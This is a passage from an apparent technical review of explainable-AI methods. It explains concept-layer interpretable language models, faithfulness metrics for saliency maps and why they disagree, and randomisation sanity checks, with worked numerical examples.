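Some researchers go further and would stop explaining opaque models altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. A lender, for example, could use a scorecard that deducts 35 points for a recent job change and 20 for existing debt. Anyone can see how a change in an applicant's details would affect the score, and the theorems of Bilodeau and of Han don't cover models this simple. The lender would still have to choose a reference applicant to say which deductions led to a refusal.

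A scorecard can't write text or read a radiograph, so this proposal used to have little to offer people who work with large networks. Madsen and colleagues tried to extend it to language models in August 2026. The model that Guide Labs trained on masked text, described earlier, is called Steerling-8B and has about 8 billion parameters. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes certain explanations valid. Besides their two conditions for faithfulness, this requires three more:

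- The quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- The descriptions that people see match what the quantities represent.
- The explained quantities account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Most of this concerns concepts such as "state elections" or "sarcasm", not words in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. A layer near the end of the model then expresses the score of each possible next token as a sum:

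score = contributions of all the concepts + remainder

Suppose a token's score is 5, of which "cooking" contributes 3, "allergies" 1.5 and everything else 0.5. Removing "cooking" lowers the score to exactly 2, because the model computes the score by adding these numbers. No saliency method can guarantee such an exact result for an ordinary network. The arithmetic is exact even if a label is wrong. For example, a quantity labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so accurate labels are a separate condition.

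For the words of the prompt, the explanation is a form of occlusion that replaces one token with the mask used throughout training and records the drop in the score. This avoids off-distribution inputs, but occlusion can still miss information that the prompt repeats. Users of an interpretable model therefore still have to make some of the usual choices about input scores.

Madsen and colleagues mainly set out to measure whether interpretability makes a model worse. They trained models of different sizes, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made models slightly worse, but the effect did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of their output through those concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used roughly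 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

The company produced these results itself and compared its model with small open models, not the strongest available. The results are good evidence that a language model can include such a layer and remain useful. They don't address this section's opening question, because a model can score well on both benchmarks and concept prediction without helping a developer find faults faster. Advocates of end-task testing would hold an interpretable model to the same standard as a saliency map.

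### When the task or the model is not the user's to choose

Developers often can't state the end task in advance. The researchers who applied LIME to newsgroup posts, described earlier, found that their classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". Testing that word directly would have taken a handful of runs, but nobody would have thought to do it without a reason to suspect the headers. A saliency map can suggest where to look for unknown faults, even if it is sometimes wrong. The developer can then check each suggestion by changing the input.

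This is a good argument for keeping saliency methods, but researchers can still test how well the methods help people find faults. They can plant a fault in a model, such as a watermark that determines the label, and count how often each method leads people to it. The count is less informative when the planted faults are less realistic, and the most important faults may be ones that nobody thought to plant.

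Replacing the model is often not an option either. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can't retrain it with a concept layer, and a biologist who submits sequences to a web page can't choose the model behind it. Even a lender that owns its model would have to show that an interpretable replacement predicts defaults as well as the old one. These users can still test their current models directly. For example, a hospital that suspects its pneumonia model relies on the tags printed on radiographs can swap the tags on a hundred images and see whether the predictions change.

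## Whether faithfulness metrics measure one thing

Swapping the tags on a hundred radiographs tests whether a model relies on one feature that the hospital already suspects. Faithfulness metrics apply the same idea to a whole saliency map. They alter features according to the map's scores and compare the change in the model's output with the change the map implies. These metrics can rank the same two maps in opposite orders, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. A user therefore can't calculate just any one of them and pick the method that does best.

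### How the metrics work

As before, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with RISE, test whether a map puts the features in the right order. For deletion, the software removes features in steps, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the output after each step. For insertion, it starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the features in the same order:

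deletion curve at step k = v(all features except the top k)

insertion curve at step k = v(the top k features)

The area under each curve, roughly its average height, gives a single score. As *Sparks of Explainability* explains, a low area is better for deletion and a high area for insertion. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, the output should drop sharply soon after they are removed and recover soon after they are restored.

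Papers sometimes define "deletion" differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula that removes the least important features first. Its deletion curve therefore uses the same model inputs as the insertion curve, and the area under one is 1 minus the area under the other if both use the same replacement values. Under the usual definition, the two curves are separate tests.

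DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text in 2020. Both metrics test a rationale R, a set of words that an explanation singles out. A user can get a rationale from a saliency map by taking the k highest-scoring words.

comprehensiveness = v(all) − v(all except R)

sufficiency = v(all) − v(R)

Here v is the probability of the model's predicted class. Suppose a model gives "the soup was superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "superb" alone 0.90, and "the soup was" 0.50. The rationale "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, which is how far the probability drops when the rationale is removed, and a sufficiency of 0.05, which is how far it drops when only the rationale is kept. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A rationale that contains the whole text always has a sufficiency of 0, so these scores are only useful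 for comparing rationales of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average over several lengths, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent.

Infidelity, from the paper by Yeh and colleagues that also defined max-sensitivity, tests the scores themselves. The user chooses a set of changes I to subtract from the input, and the metric compares the drop that the map predicts with the actual drop:

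infidelity = average of (φ1I1 + ... + φdId − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A perfect map has an infidelity of 0. Because the formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, the attributions must be per unit of input. For integrated gradients, this means dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020, is more lenient. It resets random groups of n features to the baseline and calculates the correlation between two numbers for each group S:

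the sum of φi over the features in S, and v(all) − v(all except S)

Suppose that resetting each of four features from 1 to 0, one at a time, lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with exactly those scores has a correlation of 1, the best possible value, and an infidelity of 0. Doubling every score leaves the correlation at 1 but raises the infidelity to 39.5.

### Opposite results for the same map

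These metrics conflict in the two-feature example, min(x1 + x2, 1) at (2, 1). For the rationale {x1}, the output is 1 with x1 alone, so the sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score here. The output is also 1 without x1, so the comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score here. The metrics disagree because x1 is enough to produce the output but not necessary for it.

A single metric can also give contradictory results if the user changes its settings. The next table compares the vanilla gradient, (0, 0), with integrated gradients per unit of input, (1/3, 1/3). Infidelity is the average of the squared errors.

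| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by (0, 0) | Squared error | Drop predicted by (1/3, 1/3) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, the gradient map gets a perfect infidelity score of 0 and integrated gradients gets 5/18. If the test removes both features together, the gradient map gets 1 and integrated gradients gets a perfect 0. In a mixture of the two tests, integrated gradients scores better when more than 5/23 of the trials (about 22 per cent) remove both features. Which method scores better therefore depends on what the test removes, so a reported infidelity score is incomplete without that information.

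Faithfulness correlation is undefined when n = 1, because both drops are 0 and a correlation needs some variation. Deletion and insertion can still be computed, but their scores don't depend on the map. Whichever feature goes first, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0 for deletion and 0, 1 and 1 for insertion, so both average 2/3. For the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1), both averages are 1/3. The scores depend only on whether the model needs one feature or both, so a user who saw only these numbers might wrongly conclude that the capped model's maps were bad at deletion and good at insertion, and that the product's maps were the reverse.

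These conflicts don't require a model that levels off. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features whose output never falls when a feature is added. The output is 20 with all four, and removing them one at a time lowers it by the 12, 3, 2 and 1 used above. Three maps then compete, and each supplies its two highest-scoring features as a rationale:

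| Map | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one metric. The map with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two, because the individual effects of features 1 and 2 are poor predictors of their combined effect. Developers who use different metrics could therefore choose different saliency methods for the same model and input.

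Insertion and deletion disagree on real images too. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) studied models that read microscope slides cut into tiles. It scored rankings of the tiles by how fast the prediction recovered as the top tiles were restored, how far it fell when they were removed, and how accurate the model was on the selected tiles alone. No ranking was best on all three, and the paper treats the scores as complementary.

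### Inputs unlike the training data

Every metric so far runs the model on altered inputs, and most of these are off-distribution. If the output falls when a grey patch covers part of a photograph, the model may have needed what was under the patch or may respond badly to grey patches, and the metric can't distinguish the two. Saliency methods that remove features have the same problem, so a method may score well on a metric because both make the same error. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that occlusion generally does well on popular faithfulness metrics while integrated gradients and input times gradient do not. Occlusion has an obvious advantage on metrics that, like it, hide parts of the input and measure the change in output.

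Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement value matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, then ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch: painting it black, painting it white, filling it with the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from attending to the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the saliency methods. Lower is better, and gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses the target label's gradients.

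| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the order of removal hardly mattered. Even random removal gave an area of 0.355, close to the 1/3 expected from random guessing among three classes. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think this caused the result. The best methods beat random removal by 0.176 with attention masking and by 0.009 with black patches.

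Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches. The evidence is weak for the two leading methods, whose 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every column. The way patches are removed does clearly affect whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. The model was also right about only 57 per cent of the scans, and the researchers say the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

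Their study also shows that the ranking depends on whether a method uses a target label. Attention rollout doesn't use one, so they also made label-free versions of the other methods by averaging the maps over the three classes and using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's area (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Part of Grad-CAM's lead had therefore come from being given the class that the test measured.

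Attention masking avoids strange pixel values, but it works only on transformers. Even there, it may not solve the whole problem, because a transformer trained on complete scans has not been trained to handle missing patches.

### Attempts to repair the metrics

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the model practice with the altered images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe the procedure:

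1. Calculate a saliency map for every image in the training data.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each image, for example the top 10 per cent.
3. Train a new model with the same structure and initial weights on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original model's. A large drop suggests that the method found pixels that mattered.

ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, so a drop in accuracy reflects missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs. But the maps explain the original model, not the retrained one. In the earlier lending example, job changes and house moves always went together, but the model used only the job change, so a faithful map marks the job change. If ROAR deletes that column and trains a new model, the new model learns to use the house move and is just as accurate, so the faithful map appears to have marked nothing important.

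ROAR also does not directly test the explanation of a specific input, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out. It therefore can't tell a radiologist whether the map for one particular scan is faithful. It requires a lot of computation too, because each method and each share of removed pixels needs its own training run. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments for both reasons.

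The shape of the removed region can also give away the answer. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a bird and the software paints them grey, a retrained model can learn to recognise the bird-shaped patch. ROAD, or remove-and-debias, addresses this leak by filling the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to see. It does not retrain the model. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* includes ROAD among the metrics whose results are inconsistent across models, datasets and stages of training. Filling a gap from its surroundings is also a choice of baseline. It would make a small lesion look like the healthy tissue around it, which is sensible if the user wants to know what the lesion contributed, but a large lesion might leave enough at its edges for the software to reconstruct part of it.

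F-Fidelity removes only a random part of the pixels that a map marks, which keeps the altered image closer to the original, and briefly trains the existing model on images with parts missing. According to *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), this approach still alters the model that the user wants to explain and has trouble distinguishing between competing maps. The partial removal may cause the second problem, because it shrinks the measured difference between a good map and a mediocre one.

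Madsen and colleagues trained a language model on masked text, so the test can mask its inputs without making them unlike its training data or altering the model. Users of a finished model have to accept one of those two problems, but they can at least repeat the test with different replacement values to see whether the result depends on them.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can't decide which metric to trust by comparing results with the correct saliency map, because nobody has that map for an ordinary model. Hedström and colleagues called this the "meta-evaluation problem" in 2023. Researchers have instead looked for properties that any trustworthy metric should have.

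Tomsett and colleagues took their standard for judging metrics from psychology, where a good test should give consistent results. They trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes, which it did with 86 per cent accuracy, and applied four saliency methods, including vanilla gradient, input times gradient and a version of SHAP. As a baseline, they added edge detection, which draws outlines without using the model. One type of metric was the average drop in output as pixels were deleted in order of relevance, starting from either the most or the least relevant. Another was the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop when that pixel alone was changed. They used the dataset's average and random colours as replacement values.

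They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods, and measured how far the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to measure how consistently a metric ranks saliency methods across images. α is 1 if the metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. They also checked whether two metrics gave the same maps high scores. They found that scores varied widely, changed with details such as the value used to replace removed pixels, and could be unreliable for individual maps. They concluded that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

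Disagreement between images is weaker evidence than disagreement between metrics on the same maps. One method may be more faithful for a photograph of a ship and another for a photograph of a frog, and an accurate metric would then rank them differently for each image. The experiment used one small network and changed single pixels, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are in current models.

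Diagnosticity tests a metric against known cases. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes the idea from Chan and colleagues, who defined it in 2022:

diagnosticity = the share of pairs in which the metric scores the more faithful explanation higher

A metric that picks the right explanation in 80 of 100 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.8, while guessing would give 0.5. Pairs with a known answer are hard to find. Chan and colleagues compared explanations with random ones, and in the 2025 paper, language models were edited so that the reason for an answer is known. For example, a model might answer that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer, and the faithful explanation is the one that cites this fact. Telling explanations from random ones is a weak test of a metric, however, because a user choosing between SHAP and integrated gradients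 needs a metric that can distinguish between two reasonable maps.

A model's confidence can also distort a faithfulness metric. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compares programs that detect faked images. A good detector gives a fake a probability close to 1, and this saturation compresses its deletion curve. An initial analysis with deletion curves ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other metric. The researchers instead divided each image into 64 patches, removed one at a time, and correlated the ranks of the patches' Grad-CAM scores with the ranks of the changes in output. They argue that saturation doesn't affect this measure because it ignores the size of the changes. Ranking does remove the effect of scale, but if all 64 changes are close to zero, their order may be mostly noise. Removing patches one at a time also misses evidence that appears twice,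 as the capped model shows.

A metric becomes less informative once someone optimises for it. Møller and colleagues trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. They report that its maps also did well on other tests, which is stronger evidence than a high score on the metric it was trained to maximise. They also state when the best ranking by area picks out the best group of features at every size: each best group must contain the next smaller one. This condition can easily fail in language. Suppose "fine" alone raises the probability of a positive review to 0.6, "not" and "bad" together raise it to 0.9, and no other pair raises it above 0.6. The best single word is "fine", but the best pair leaves it out, so no ranking can put "fine" first and also have the best pair as its top two words.

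### Steering a language model's internal features

Researchers can also intervene inside a model instead of altering its inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of 32,768 internal features, with only a few of them active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. These internal features are parts of the model's calculation, whereas "feature" elsewhere in this discussion means part of the input.

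The experiment used sentences from film reviews and had three steps:

1. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative reviews using the internal features.
2. Score each internal feature's importance to the probe with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient.
3. Change each feature inside GPT-2, either by setting it to zero or by adding to it (steering), and measure how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changes.

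For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other. Across 116 features, the rank correlations between the sizes of their scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The scores agreed much less with the effects of steering. The size of a feature's score correlated with the size of its effect at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and at 0.20 for input times gradient. For the direction of the effect, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero after correction for the number of tests.

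The results for size and direction also differed when the researchers scored single sentences. SHAP scores for the sentence at hand predicted the direction of an effect better than scores averaged over many sentences. But with the same probe, the averaged scores better predicted the size of the effect among active features (a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08). Which version of SHAP ranks higher therefore depends on whether the metric measures size or direction.

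Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the attributions picked out the affected features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52.

This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may seem, because the attributions explain the probe but the interventions measure GPT-2. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", the scores could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail the test. The researchers chose this mismatch to find out whether the features matter to the language model, and they acknowledge that they tested only one model, one layer and one task. Their warning that agreement among methods does not show that any of them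 is faithful still holds. For a linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so they agree completely whether or not GPT-2 uses the features they rank highest.

### One requirement that leaves choices open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because faithfulness is a single requirement with parts left blank. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form, which has three parts:

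- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which to run the model;
- the assessment, which is the response that counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which turns the results into one number.

They prove that each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table adapts their account to the metrics defined above.

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
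|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The predicted drop is close to the actual drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of n features at the baseline | Higher total scores go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The output falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The output stays high | One comparison |
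| Deletion | The input without its top features, at each step | The output is low | Average |
| Insertion | The top features alone, at each step | The output is high | Average |

Small differences in how metrics score a change can reverse a result. One of the eight metrics, the prediction gap on important features, adds noise to the top features and counts a change in the output in either direction, whereas comprehensiveness counts only drops in the map's favour. If a map marks a word as important and removing that word raises the label's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, comprehensiveness is −0.2, although the word clearly affected the prediction. A metric that ignores the sign would count the same change as 0.2 in the map's favour.

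Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because they define different quantities, not because they measure the same quantity imperfectly. More data would not bring the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of {x1} together, because both are already exact. Shanklin and colleagues also reject the explanation that the metrics' inventors have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, on the grounds that all eight metrics test whether an explanation's claims about the model are true of the model's outputs.

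The claim being tested is still unspecified. The rationale {x1} could mean that the output depends on x1, which is false, or that x1 is enough for the output, which is true. A saliency map is even more ambiguous, since a user could read it as a prediction of how far the output would fall if a feature were removed, as a ranking of features, or as a way of selecting the top few. Its faithfulness can be checked only after its purpose has settled which reading applies.

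Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival ideas of faithfulness is less secure. The common form covers only metrics that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so the eight metrics were bound to share that standard. ROAR doesn't fit because it changes the model. Some people take faithfulness to mean that an explanation follows the model's internal calculation, and a test of that wouldn't fit either. Shanklin and colleagues mention this idea as a possible rival and limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they examined. Within those limits, their argument explains the conflicts in the two-feature example better than either alternative.

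It also partly supports each side of the earlier debate. Those who want faithfulness to be the single standard are right that an explanation should make true claims about the model, and the answer is definite once a user has chosen the claim, the comparisons and the aggregation. But the word "faithful" doesn't specify those choices, so a method that "scores highest on faithfulness" does so under one particular set of them, and a user with a different purpose may need a different set.

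The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness doesn't support giving up on faithfulness. "x1 is enough" and "x1 is necessary" are separate statements about the capped model, and a user who finds that one is true and the other false learns more than they would from either metric alone. Others would give up on faithfulness because its metrics conflict. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study that found some of the metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another that doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible goal for models of networks such as molecules. Boggust and colleagues had already called that goal unproductive for saliency methods in general.

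A metric can test the right claim and still measure it inaccurately. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier depends on the word "Posting" should test its removal, because sufficiency is a different question. The developer must then decide whether to delete, mask or replace the word, and an unfamiliar gap in the text could lower the output by itself. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and part of the measurement in others. If the developer wants to know what the model would do with posts that have no headers, the right comparison is real posts without headers, which need no replacement value.

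A vendor could abuse the freedom to choose by calculating all eight metrics and reporting whichever one favours its product, and every number would be correct. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation with a reason for each, and they work through the reasons for one bank's method of writing credit-denial notices. An outsider can then object that the reasons don't fit the use, which they can't do if the report gives only a faithfulness score of 0.8. The safeguard is stronger if the vendor must commit to these choices before seeing the scores.

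## What tests of sensitivity show

A sensitivity test measures how much a saliency map changes when the tester changes the model, the target label or the input and runs the saliency method again. The metrics in the last section instead use a single map to alter the input, then record how the model responds. To interpret a sensitivity test, the tester has to know how much the map should have changed, and most disputes about these tests concern this expected change.

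### Randomising the model

A network's saliency maps should change if all its learned parameters are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

The weight test starts from a trained network and randomises its weights layer by layer, from the output to the input. After each step, the tester compares the new saliency map with the original. For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 steps. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

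The label test trains a second network of the same design on the same data with the labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the training examples right. The networks could do this only by memorising the examples, and on new images they did no better than guessing. If a method gives much the same map for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

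The researchers measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, with their signs;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The table summarises their results. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

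| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, though little by SSIM | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
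| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fails, according to the paper's summary |

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure, though. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after the model's weights were randomized as those of guided backpropagation did.

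Integrated gradients and input times gradient got mixed results because both multiply by the input. For example, if three pixels have the values (0, 0.1, 1) and the trained model's gradient is (2, −3, 1), input times gradient gives (0, −0.3, 1). With a random gradient of (−1, 2, −2), it gives (0, 0.2, −2). The two maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, for a rank correlation of 1, but in opposite orders when signs are kept, for a rank correlation of −1. A heatmap of absolute values therefore looks like the input image in both cases. The model's effect appears in the sign, so users of either method should display it.

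### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

A small example shows why. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the network has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter multiplies its numbers by the pixels and adds the results, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. The ReLU keeps only the positive results, which come from the first two filters. Both of these filters have a positive first number, because a negative one would have made the result negative. Adding the two filters cancels their second numbers and gives (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch.

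The backward pass also weights each active filter by its effect on the target label. With random weights, about half of these effects are positive and half negative. The vanilla gradient uses both halves, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative half, and with many filters the remaining copies still add up to the patch. A different label selects a different random half, which adds up to the same picture.

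Saliency maps also resemble the output of an edge detector because of how convolutional networks are built. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter has learned nothing.

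Nie and colleagues extended the result to deeper random networks, but it does not apply directly to trained networks because their filters are no longer random. Guided backpropagation could therefore reproduce the input image in a random network and still be affected by training in a trained one.

### When an unchanged map is correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this does happen, and that the original test could not detect it. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is blank. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network also responds mainly to it, so correct maps of the two networks would look alike. The same objection applies to the label test, because a network that memorises shuffled labels can recognise each picture only by its digit.

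They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, each picture showed a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The network for this task was about 77 per cent accurate.

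On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient both marked the relevant object and mostly ignored the other one. Maps from random networks covered both objects. These results are example maps judged by eye, so they don't show how often guided backpropagation succeeds, but they do refute the claim that it never responds to what a network has learned. Comparing two trained networks is also closer to what a developer does than comparing a trained network with a random one.

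*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) further explains why a good map may change little when a layer is randomised. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. If the skip connection carries the value 5 and the layer adds 0.2, randomising the layer might turn the 0.2 into −0.1, so the total falls only from 5.2 to 4.9. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and found that its 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also barely changed, as good maps should when the scores stay similar. Someone interviewed by Boggust and colleagues made a similar objection, that a randomised layer may have been redundant.

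The layers that keep their trained weights also limit how far a map can change. If their output doesn't depend on a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network's output depend on it. Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Suppose one group of units sends signals ten times as strong as those from another group of the same size, and both pass through random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it in only about 3 per cent of random draws of the weights.

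### Why random noise passes

Bad maps can also pass. One factor in SSIM compares the patterns of two patches, A and B:

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

Here C is a small constant. A method that ignores the model and returns fresh random noise every time would get an excellent result on this test. The covariance between its maps averages zero, so if each patch has a variance of 0.05 and C is 0.001, the factor is about 0.001/0.101, or 0.01, which counts as an almost complete change. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of the vanilla gradient's good result may come from its speckle.

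A pass is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers still run the weight test on new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image network and takes the low similarity as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because noise would also have produced low similarity.

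Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than the vanilla gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. The result needs some caution because blurring removes the most detail from regions full of edges, which could favour methods that mark edges, and because several of the researchers helped to invent LRP, which ranks low on the randomisation test.

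They still recommend the test, but only for checking whether randomisation changes a map at all, not for ranking the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out input features that the remaining trained layers ignore, and the part of the map that comes through skip connections, although the second correction has to suit each network's design. A simpler precaution is to record how much the outputs changed, because if they hardly changed, an unchanged map is only weak evidence against the method.

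### Changing the target label

This test keeps the model and input the same and compares the maps for different labels. Nie and colleagues ran it on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a trained VGG-16 network. The vanilla gradient's map changed greatly from label to label. The maps from guided backpropagation and its predecessor, deconvolution, stayed almost the same, even for labels chosen at random. Nie and colleagues show only one photograph, but they say the result agrees with earlier observations by other researchers.

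How much a map should change between labels depends on the labels. "Husky" and "shih-tzu" both depend on evidence of a dog, so their maps should overlap. Suppose the dog's body adds 6 to both scores, and its blue eyes add 3 to "husky" and nothing to "shih-tzu". A map for "husky" marks the body more strongly than the eyes, which is correct but does little to explain why the model chose a husky over a shih-tzu. A contrastive map, which explains the difference between the two scores, gives the body 0 and the eyes 3.

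*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tests whether methods can answer such questions. It counts ten methods, five for convolutional networks and five for transformers, but one of them appears in both groups. The researchers adapted methods to contrastive questions where necessary and ran them on four networks and three sets of photographs. Their metric for a pair of labels starts from a map of the evidence for the rival label over the predicted one. It blacks out the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and summarises this gap:

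probability of the predicted label − probability of the rival label

A higher result is supposed to be better. The table gives the results for two of the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| ResNet-50 | Score | ViT-Base, a transformer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.1 | Iterated integrated attributions | 20.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | Transformer Attribution, a relative of LRP | 18.5 |
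| Score-CAM | 22.1 | Generic Attention Explainability | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | Attention rollout | 14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | Grad-CAM for transformers | 12.5 |

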